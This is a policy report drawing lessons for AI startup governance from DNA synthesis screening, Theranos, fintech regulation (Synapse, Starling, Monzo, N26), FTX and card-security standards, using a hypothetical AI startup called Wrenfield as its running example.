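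The competition therefore teaches participants a simple version of evaluation and deployment restraint before they have customers. Some participants later start companies. There seems to be no study of whether they run safer companies than other founders, and a founder under pressure from investors could easily forget a form they filled in at 20. Still, research on imprinting suggests that early staff bring their previous ways of working with them. The organisers of AI hackathons and student competitions could copy the idea with little effort by requiring each team to describe how someone could misuse its product, and barring teams that release something they agreed to keep private.

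### How suppliers check orders for DNA

A biologist can send a DNA sequence to a supplier and receive the physical molecule by post. In 2006 a reporter from The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). In 2009 five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a shared protocol for checking both sequences and customers. The five had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the consortium's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Each could therefore start checking without losing much business to the other four.

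Software compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and a person reviews the matches. The hardest decision is often whether to trust the buyer, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, find that recent guidance agrees on checking every customer's identity. For a worrying sequence, the supplier should also check that the customer is a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose. Suppliers should also check resellers and other intermediaries. The know-your-customer proposals for cloud computing follow the same logic, but a cloud company can rent out chips without knowing what customers run on them, while a DNA supplier has to read the sequence to make the product.

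The protocol was voluntary. To join the consortium, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but as of 2022 the consortium didn't test it again. Little evidence on compliance has been published. For *Screening State of Play*, researchers contacted 56 suppliers and other organisations, and 18 gave an interview or written answers. Of these, 15 were the consortium or its members, which are probably more careful than other suppliers. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* describes practices across the industry as "highly uneven" and adds that careful suppliers pay for screening and may then lose customers to faster ones that skip it.

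The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later tied it to money, as the table shows.

| Rules | Who has to follow them | Who judges the screening | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium protocol (2009) | Its members | The consortium, when a company joins | Suppliers that don't join |
| Federal framework (2024) | Laboratories with federal life-science funding, when they buy | Mainly the supplier itself | Privately funded buyers |
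| National policy (2026) | The same laboratories, in full from October 2027 | A federal standards agency | Privately funded buyers |

The White House's science office (OSTP) released the first of the two federal rules, the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, in April 2024. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, so suppliers went a year and a half without knowing how the rules would change.

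Under the 2024 framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* points out. The new policy is considerably stricter. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that laboratories with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from approved suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of a DNA sequence), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems and test them with simulated attacks.

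A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal funding and a researcher could save $100 by using an unapproved supplier. At worst, the purchase puts $1 billion at risk:

$100 ÷ $1,000,000,000 = 1 in 10 million

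The saving is worthwhile for the university only if the chance of the full penalty is smaller than that. Most universities will probably block unapproved suppliers in their purchasing systems, so individual researchers never have to think about it.

This would affect Wrenfield even though it takes no federal money. If its software buys DNA for a university laboratory, it would have to use approved suppliers or lose the customer. Wrenfield might apply the same list to all its customers, because keeping two lists is more work. However, it could still offer a privately funded laboratory a cheaper supplier that doesn't screen.

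NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to close this gap. Two bipartisan bills were pending in November 2026, and large American suppliers have endorsed a law that covers the whole market. These suppliers have a commercial motive, since they already pay for screening and their competitors may not. The first companies to adopt a costly precaution can become its most effective lobbyists, and some AI developers that have slowed down are now asking for rules that would slow their rivals too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) notes that American rules could also influence foreign suppliers that want American customers.

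Screening by most DNA suppliers may not be enough, because someone who wants dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% to identify worrying sequences in realistic tests. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, add that public information shouldn't reveal which suppliers would let a bad order through. Anyone who tests AI startups for dangerous failures will face the same conflict, because naming the companies that fail would put pressure on them but also show attackers where to go.

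### Theranos: investors who didn't check

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, when she was 19. She said its machine could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The company raised more than $700 million, and investors valued it at about $9 billion in 2014. Its early backers included the venture capitalist Tim Draper. Most of the later money came from wealthy families and individuals, including the heirs of Walmart's founder, the DeVos family and Rupert Murdoch.

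Theranos's board in 2014 had famous members but was poorly suited to judging a blood test. It included two former secretaries of state, a former defence secretary and several retired senators and military officers. One director was a surgeon and another had led the federal public health agency, but none had made a career in laboratory testing. Holmes also held more than 99% of the votes, so even a sceptical board would have struggled to overrule her.

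Theranos's investors skipped some basic checks. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the company ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines, and its 2014 revenue was a little over $100,000, though it had told investors to expect more than $100 million. An independent laboratory could have compared its results with standard tests on the same patients. Holmes also gave investors a favourable report carrying Pfizer's logo. Theranos had added the logo, which a call to Pfizer would have revealed. At her trial, a representative of the DeVos family's investment firm said the firm had been careful not to upset Holmes in case she stopped inviting it to invest.

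Executives at the pharmacy chain Walgreens likewise feared that a rival chain would get the deal with Theranos. Walgreens hired a laboratory expert before offering Theranos's tests in its shops. Theranos wouldn't let him inspect its laboratory properly, but Walgreens went ahead anyway. By contrast, Google's venture arm sent someone to take a test at a Walgreens, became suspicious and didn't invest.

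Two junior laboratory employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, saw that the tests were unreliable and reported the company to regulators. Shultz did so even though his grandfather, George Shultz, sat on the board. Both also spoke to John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal, who published his first article on the company in October 2015. Federal inspectors then found problems that put patients in immediate danger. Theranos closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

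Theranos's investors stood to lose their money if the machine didn't work, but they failed to check because they were excited and afraid of missing the deal. An AI startup's investors have less reason to investigate a danger that would mostly harm other people, and the same excitement and fear can discourage them from questioning popular founders.

### What carries over to AI companies

A company that develops a new drug can't sell it in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has seen evidence that it is safe and effective. This gives the company a reason to keep careful records from its first animal studies, because the FDA may reject data it can't trust and the company would have to repeat the work. Investors want those records too. Wrenfield's investors preferred an early launch to six more months of testing, but they would gain nothing by skipping the tests if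 regulators required them before launch.

Theranos avoided much of this review because the FDA generally didn't examine tests that a laboratory developed and ran itself. The company could sell results to patients without first proving to the agency that its machine worked. It behaved much as a company would if it needed no approval before selling its product, so it may be a better guide to most AI startups than a typical drug company is, although most founders are not frauds.

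Some AI companies do need regulatory approval before they can sell their products, such as those that make certain medical devices. Most don't, and a general-purpose AI agent can reach customers on the day its engineers finish it. Most AI startups therefore lack the main reason that early discipline is worthwhile in drug development. This matters most for deployment restraint, because the law makes a drug company wait, whereas Wrenfield would have to choose to wait while its competitors carried on.

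A government or foundation that funds AI research could require evaluations and security measures, much as NIH required containment. Like NIH's rules, these conditions would not bind companies that rely on private money, such as venture-funded startups. The new DNA policy suggests a partial remedy. It regulates what funded laboratories may buy, which puts pressure on suppliers that receive no grants themselves. A public agency could similarly require its grantees to use only AI products that have passed an outside test.

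DNA screening also works without a regulator reviewing the finished product. Similar screening would suit model providers better than companies that rent out chips, because model providers can usually see requests. But recognising a sequence from a known pathogen is a clearer task than guessing why someone is asking about toxins, so AI providers are likely to get more false alarms than DNA suppliers.

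The lessons from Cambridge and from laboratory leases are harder to apply to AI startups. A biotechnology company that had spent millions of dollars on a building in Cambridge couldn't move it to Somerville, while a young AI company can often change its model provider in days. Few AI startups need a construction loan, so the closest equivalent to Biogen's bank is probably a large customer or an insurer that won't sign a contract without independent proof of testing.

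AI startups need technically competent checks as much as biotechnology companies do. Theranos's investors could have insisted on a test of its machine, with or without the FDA, for a tiny fraction of what they invested. An investor in Wrenfield could pay a toxicologist for two days' work before signing. At $2,000 a day, that would cost $4,000, or less than 0.03% of a $15 million Series A.

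## Fintech firms that grew under banks' and regulators' conditions

Financial technology (fintech) startups handle other people's money from the start, so banks and regulators set conditions for them earlier than anyone does for most AI companies. Some have grown from thousands of customers to millions within a few years, which makes them a good test of whether conditions set early still work after such fast growth.

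### How a startup borrows a bank's licence

A company that takes deposits needs a banking licence, which can take years and a lot of capital to get. Many American startups avoid this by working through a sponsor bank, a licensed bank that holds the money while the startup runs the app and finds customers. Wrenfield depends on its model provider similarly. But a model provider is mostly enforcing its own terms, while a sponsor bank has more reason to supervise because the law makes it responsible for checking customers' identities, watching for money laundering and following consumer protection rules, even when the startup does the work.

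Sponsor banks are usually small. US law caps the debit-card fees of banks with at least $10 billion in assets but exempts smaller ones, so a small bank and a startup have more fee income to share. Some startups also use a middleman that connects many apps to several banks. The table follows $1,000 through such an arrangement. The bank answers to regulators for every step.

| Step | Where the money is | Who does the work |
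|---|---|---|
| The customer opens an account | Not deposited yet | The app collects a name and an identity document |
| The customer deposits $1,000 | In a pooled account at the bank, with other customers' money | The middleman adds $1,000 to the customer's balance in its ledger |
| The customer spends $40 by card | The bank pays $40 out of the pool | The middleman cuts the balance to $960 |
| The day ends | $960 is still in the pool | The middleman and the bank compare the pool with the sum of all balances |

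Bankers call the pool a "for benefit of" account because the fintech manages the money for its users without owning it, as PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Update* explains. The bank might see a single $10 million account, while the middleman's ledger has 20,000 lines showing whose money it is. If the ledger is wrong, the bank may not be able to correct it from its own records.

### The missing records at Synapse

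Synapse, a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz, was one of these middlemen and kept the ledgers for dozens of apps and four banks. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. A buyer agreed to pay $9.7 million for its assets but withdrew within three weeks, and Synapse dismissed its last staff on 24 May, according to Banking Dive. More than 100,000 people lost access to their accounts.

Fortune (2025) reported that one of the apps, Yotta, had promised users that their deposits were as safe as in an insured bank account. But federal deposit insurance pays out when a bank fails, and none of these banks had failed. *Thousands lose savings in Synapse fintech collapse* (2024) describes a former teacher, Kayla Morris, who had saved more than $280,000 from selling her home and learned that she would get back $500. Yotta's 13,725 affected customers had deposited $64.9 million and were offered $11.8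 million, or 18%.

Nobody knows exactly how much money is missing. Early court filings suggested that customers were owed about $265 million and the banks held $219 million, a gap of $46 million, according to Fintech Business Weekly. PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report* reports that the court-appointed trustee, Jelena McWilliams, later put the possible shortfall at between $65 million and $96 million. She wrote in a report published by her law firm, Cravath (2025), that the shortfall appeared to predate the bankruptcy. If so, the apps had been showing customers balances that the banks couldn't fully cover.

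Evolve Bank & Trust, which held most of the disputed money, has accused Synapse of keeping inconsistent records and the other banks of withholding information, according to American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims*. Synapse's co-founder, Sankaet Pathak, alleges that about $92 million went missing at Evolve. The trustee stopped trying to match the records because Synapse had no money left to pay for the work.

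### What supervisors found at Evolve, and what customers got back

According to the ABA Banking Journal, supervisors examined Evolve in August 2023, eight months before Synapse's bankruptcy. They found that the bank had no effective system for managing the risks of its fintech partnerships, and that its controls on money laundering and consumer protection were too weak (Federal Reserve Board, 2024).

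The Federal Reserve published its enforcement order against Evolve on 14 June 2024, nearly eight weeks after Synapse went bankrupt, and said the order was independent of the bankruptcy. The order bars Evolve from taking on new fintech partners without its supervisors' written approval, according to PYMNTS's *Evolve Was Served a Cease-and-Desist Order*. An earlier order could have kept new apps from partnering with Evolve but might not have repaired Synapse's ledger.

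By November 2024 the banks had paid out most of the money they said they held, according to a trustee's report from Cravath (2024). For the rest, customers have to rely on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. It sued Synapse so that victims could qualify for its fund for people harmed by companies that break consumer finance law. The CFPB's *Civil Penalty Fund* page shows that it set aside $46,248,291 for Synapse's victims on 28 November 2025.

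The allocation would cover between 51% and 77% of the shortfall if the shortfall is between $60 million and $90 million, as the agency estimated, and nearly all of it if it is $46 million. The money comes from fines that other companies paid in unrelated cases, so neither Synapse nor its banks are paying for this part of the loss. Fintech Business Weekly found that victims in other cases had waited an average of 682 days for such payments. The same wait, counted from the allocation, would end in October 2027.

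Regulators are still dealing with the companies involved. In May 2026 California's financial regulator, the DFPI, reached a consent order with Yotta, according to its *Notice to California Yotta Technologies Inc. Customers* (2026). In July the FDIC reached one with Lineage Bank, another of Synapse's banks, according to PYMNTS's *Former Synapse Partner Lineage Bank Agrees to FDIC Consent Order* (2026).

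An AI startup could leave a similar gap in the records. If Wrenfield's model provider knew the laboratories only by their end-user codes, and Wrenfield collapsed the same week someone used its software to collect the ingredients of a toxin, the provider would have a code but no name. In September 2024 the deposit insurer proposed that banks keep their own records of who owns the money in pooled accounts and check them daily. Wrenfield could similarly store an encrypted copy of its customer list with an independent company every night, to be opened only after a serious incident. This would protect customers' privacy better than giving the list to the provider, and cost little.

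### Starling and Monzo outgrew their controls

The British digital banks Starling and Monzo have their own licences, so they answer directly to regulators. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling in 2024 and Monzo in 2025 because their controls on financial crime hadn't kept pace with their growth.

| | Starling | Monzo |
|---|---|---|
| Customers before | About 43,000 in 2017 | About 600,000 in 2018 |
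| Customers after | 3.6 million in 2023 | More than 5.8 million in 2022 |
| Growth | 84-fold | Almost tenfold |
| Restriction | No new accounts for high-risk customers, from September 2021 | No new accounts for high-risk customers, from August 2020 |
| High-risk customers accepted anyway | 49,000 | More than 34,000 |
| Fine | £29.0 million | £21.1 million |

Starling's most serious failure was in an automated control. Its software was supposed to check customers against the full list of people under financial sanctions, but from 2017 it checked them against only a fraction of the list, and Starling didn't notice until January 2023. Research on imprinting suggests that automated routines are likely to last, and in Starling's case the error lasted with the routine. Wrenfield could likewise run its 200 test requests for six years without noticing that half its list of toxins had failed to load.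 A simple defence is to plant a dangerous order occasionally to see whether the software catches it.

Monzo's checks on new customers were more obviously weak. The FCA found that some people had opened accounts using well-known London landmarks as their address.

Both banks then repeatedly broke restrictions meant to limit the damage while they fixed their controls, probably partly because they were bad at recognising the high-risk customers the restrictions covered. An AI startup that promised not to serve dangerous customers would have the same problem if it couldn't identify them.

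The fines were also small relative to the banks' growth, at about £8 per customer for Starling and less than £4 for Monzo. Monzo had more than 12 million customers by April 2025, three months before its fine, according to Willkie's *FCA imposes £21 million fine on Monzo Bank for anti-money laundering deficiencies* (2025).

Fast growth can't be the only cause of such failures. Monzo's fine was the FCA's tenth in four years for banks' financial crime controls, and the others included fines for large, long-established banks such as HSBC and Santander. But growth makes any control that relies on people much harder to maintain. Suppose Wrenfield has 250 customers, who each place one order a week that a person has to check. If an employee can check 50 orders a day, one employee is enough. If Wrenfield grew as fast as Starling, six years later it would have 21,000 customers and need 84 people to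 check their orders.

### Germany's limit on new customers at N26

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, dealt with this problem by slowing the growth of N26, a digital bank founded in Berlin in 2013, but it gave the bank a milder order first. In May 2019 it told N26 to clear a backlog in its monitoring, put its procedures in writing and re-check some customers' identities, according to BaFin's *N26 GmbH* (2019). N26 was still having trouble with its controls two years later, and in June 2021 BaFin fined it €4.25 million for reporting many suspicious transactions late.

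In October 2021 BaFin ordered N26 to accept no more than 50,000 new customers a month and appointed a special commissioner to monitor its progress. BaFin's *N26 Bank GmbH* (2021) attributed the bank's shortcomings to its substantial growth and said the limit would let N26 put more resources into identity checks and monitoring. The order also capped N26's mortgage lending at €500 million.

Before the limit, N26 was signing up 170,000 customers a month, according to Sifted's *N26 growth limits lifted by German financial regulator* (2024). BaFin raised the limit to 60,000 a month in December 2023 and removed it from 1 June 2024. Over the 31 months of the limit, N26 could sign up about 1.6 million customers, compared with 5.3 million at its earlier pace. N26 says it spent more than €100 million on compliance and infrastructure in the last two years of the limit.

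The limit on N26's new accounts had two advantages over the restrictions on Starling and Monzo. Anyone with access to the bank's records could count new accounts, so N26 could obey the limit without relying on the weak controls that BaFin wanted fixed. N26 also missed out on as many as 120,000 customers for each month of delay, so its managers and investors had to satisfy BaFin before the bank could grow faster. There seems to be no public evidence that N26 exceeded the limit.

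N26's growth returned quickly after BaFin lifted the limit. Finextra's *Lifting of BaFin restrictions boosts growth at N26* reported that the bank was signing up more than 200,000 customers a month and had made its first quarterly profit, of €2.8 million, in the third quarter of 2024.

N26's controls had improved only partly. A special audit in the same year found serious deficiencies in how it managed risk, handled complaints and organised its lending. In December 2025 BaFin appointed another monitor, demanded extra capital and stopped N26's new mortgage lending in the Netherlands, according to Banking Dive. Bloomberg's *N26 Hit With BaFin Monitor in Fresh Setback for Digital Lender* (2025) reported that N26 had by then spent hundreds of millions of euros on its controls.

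Most of the deficiencies differed from those that had led to the first limit in 2021, when BaFin was concerned about money laundering, computer systems and outsourcing. N26 may have fixed much of that while newer parts of its business outgrew their controls. N26's *Zusammengefasster Lagebericht und Konzernabschluss*, its annual report for 2025, shows mortgage loans rising by 61% in a year to almost €2 billion, nearly four times the 2021 cap. A limit on one measure of growth probably has to change when the company enters a new business.

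According to Hesse (2026), in *N26 will für deutlich mehr Kunden zur Hausbank werden*, the German online bank N26 has about six million revenue-generating customers and wants at least 12 million by 2030. BaFin, the German financial regulator, had found around 40 serious deficiencies at the bank. Mike Dargan, chief executive since April 2026, gets weekly reports on fixing them but would not say whether BaFin's monitor was still at the bank.

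### Does oversight drive investors away?

N26 raised more than $900 million in October 2021, the same month as BaFin's order, although founders and investors often say that strict supervision would make it harder to raise money. Investors putting in that much would normally ask about a company's dealings with regulators, so they probably knew that N26 was in trouble with BaFin and invested anyway.

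Better evidence comes from the FCA's regulatory sandbox, which opened in 2016 and was the first of its kind. The FCA admitted groups of startups about every six months. Each startup could test a new product on a limited number of real customers, usually for around six months, with safeguards agreed in advance and an FCA official to advise it. In the first two rounds, the FCA accepted 50 of 146 applications.

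*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues, compares startups' funding before and after they entered a regulatory sandbox. Startups that entered raised about 15% more capital than they otherwise would have, and were about 50% more likely to raise any. The researchers attribute this partly to investors learning more about the startups, and partly to lower costs and less uncertainty in dealing with regulation.

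The FCA chose startups that were innovative and ready to test, and such startups might have attracted money anyway. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing startups that had already entered with others that entered later. Since the FCA eventually accepted both groups, a general difference in quality is less likely to explain the result. But a startup may apply just as its product becomes ready to sell, which is also when investors become interested, and the comparison doesn't fully remove that problem.

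The sandbox also helped the startups it supervised. An investor would probably welcome an official who explained the rules, but might not welcome one who limited the company to 50,000 customers a month. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that oversight doesn't have to deter investors, but much weaker evidence about how they respond to demanding rules. It measured funding, survival and patents, and didn't test whether customers suffered less harm. The EU's planned AI sandboxes might similarly help startups raise funding without making their products safer.

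### FTX: $2 billion and no investor on the board

Investors in the cryptocurrency exchange FTX asked for very little oversight. FTX raised almost $2 billion within about three years of its founding in 2019, and its investors valued it at $32 billion in January 2022. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture firms, invested about $214 million. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, invested $275 million after what it described as eight months of due diligence, which included reading audited accounts.

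None of FTX's investors had a seat on the main company's board, which consisted of founder Sam Bankman-Fried, another executive and an outside lawyer. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, about $8 billion of customers' money was missing. Much of it had gone to Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

John Ray, who had overseen Enron's liquidation, took over as chief executive of FTX. He told the bankruptcy court that the company had no accurate list of its bank accounts and couldn't produce a complete list of its employees. Managers approved payments by posting emojis in an online chat, and many companies in the group had never held a board meeting.

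FTX's investors could have asked for a list of its bank accounts without understanding cryptocurrency. They could also have paid an outside accountant to compare what FTX held with what it owed customers, a check that should have happened every day at Synapse. A board seat alone might not have exposed the fraud, since Bankman-Fried was hiding it, but a director who kept asking for that comparison would have forced him to produce it or explain why he couldn't.

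FTX's investors had a lot of money at stake, and most of them lost all they had invested. Competition to invest in a popular company seems to have outweighed the fear of loss, much as it did at Theranos. FTX's customers did better because the bankruptcy team recovered assets that had risen in value. Most have received at least the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse, though they missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices.

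### Card security rules that reach the smallest shops

In 2004 the large card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, combined their security rules into the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). It applies to every business that accepts cards, even a shop with one employee. The networks impose it on the banks that process card payments, and those banks write it into their contracts with shops. A network can fine the bank after a breach, and the bank usually passes the fine on to the shop. Few small shops refuse these terms, because they can't easily do without cards and all the big networks require the same standard.

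The largest businesses need an annual assessment by a qualified assessor, while a small online shop usually just fills in a questionnaire about itself. A shop that stores card numbers may have to answer more than 200 questions, but one that sends customers to a payment company's page and never sees a card number may have to answer only a couple of dozen. This gives founders a good reason not to hold the data, and that may protect customers better than asking thousands of small shops to guard it well.

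Among companies that do handle card data, compliance has been poor by the strictest measure. Verizon's payment security reports, based mainly on larger organisations with professional assessors, found that 55.4% fully complied at an interim check in 2016, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. Verizon sells security assessments, so it benefits when companies worry about these figures. Full compliance is also a demanding test. If a company had 250 separate controls and each independently had a 99.5% chance of being in place, the chance of finding all of them in place would be only about 29%:

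0.995^250 ≈ 0.29

So the 2019 figure could describe companies that had nearly every control in place, though one missing control can be enough to let a thief in. We have little reliable evidence about very small shops because they mostly assess themselves.

A PCI DSS certificate, like a SOC 2 report, also gives customers little assurance that a company will stay secure. The American retailer Target was certified in September 2013. Within about three months, thieves had used a refrigeration contractor's login to get into its network and steal details of 40 million cards.

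### Records, losses and limits on growth

How useful a condition is depends heavily on who holds the records needed to check it. BaFin could count N26's new customers, whereas Synapse's banks had to trust someone else's ledger. If a model provider requires Wrenfield to have a person approve hazardous orders, a monthly statement from Wrenfield that it does so provides almost no assurance. It would be better for the chemical suppliers to receive the approver's name with each order and refuse any order without one. The suppliers would then have their own record, and Wrenfield couldn't drop the practice without their noticing.

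A condition also works better if the company that can prevent a loss has to bear that loss. In October 2015 the American card networks generally made shops without chip readers liable for losses from counterfeit cards that card issuers had previously covered. Visa later reported that by March 2019 counterfeit-card losses had fallen by 87% at shops that had installed the readers. The chips prevented the fraud, but the new rule gave shops a reason to buy the readers. This may be hard to copy for AI startups when the possible harm far exceeds what the company could pay for.

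For such harms, a limit on growth may be more useful than a penalty. Model providers already restrict how much a new customer can use and raise the limit as it spends more. A provider could tie part of the increase to safety instead. Wrenfield might start with 250 laboratories and be allowed 500 once it had stopped all 20 disguised dangerous orders sent by an outside tester. Even a perfect score would leave a lot of doubt, because a system that missed 14% of such orders would still stop all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). To rule out a miss rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 300 orders, which might be reasonable by the time Wrenfield had thousands of customers.

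BaFin could enforce its limit on N26's growth because N26 needed its permission to operate as a German bank, and because BaFin didn't lose revenue when N26 grew more slowly. A model provider has neither advantage, and neither did Evolve, since Synapse also worked with other banks and Evolve earned fees from the partners it was supposed to supervise.
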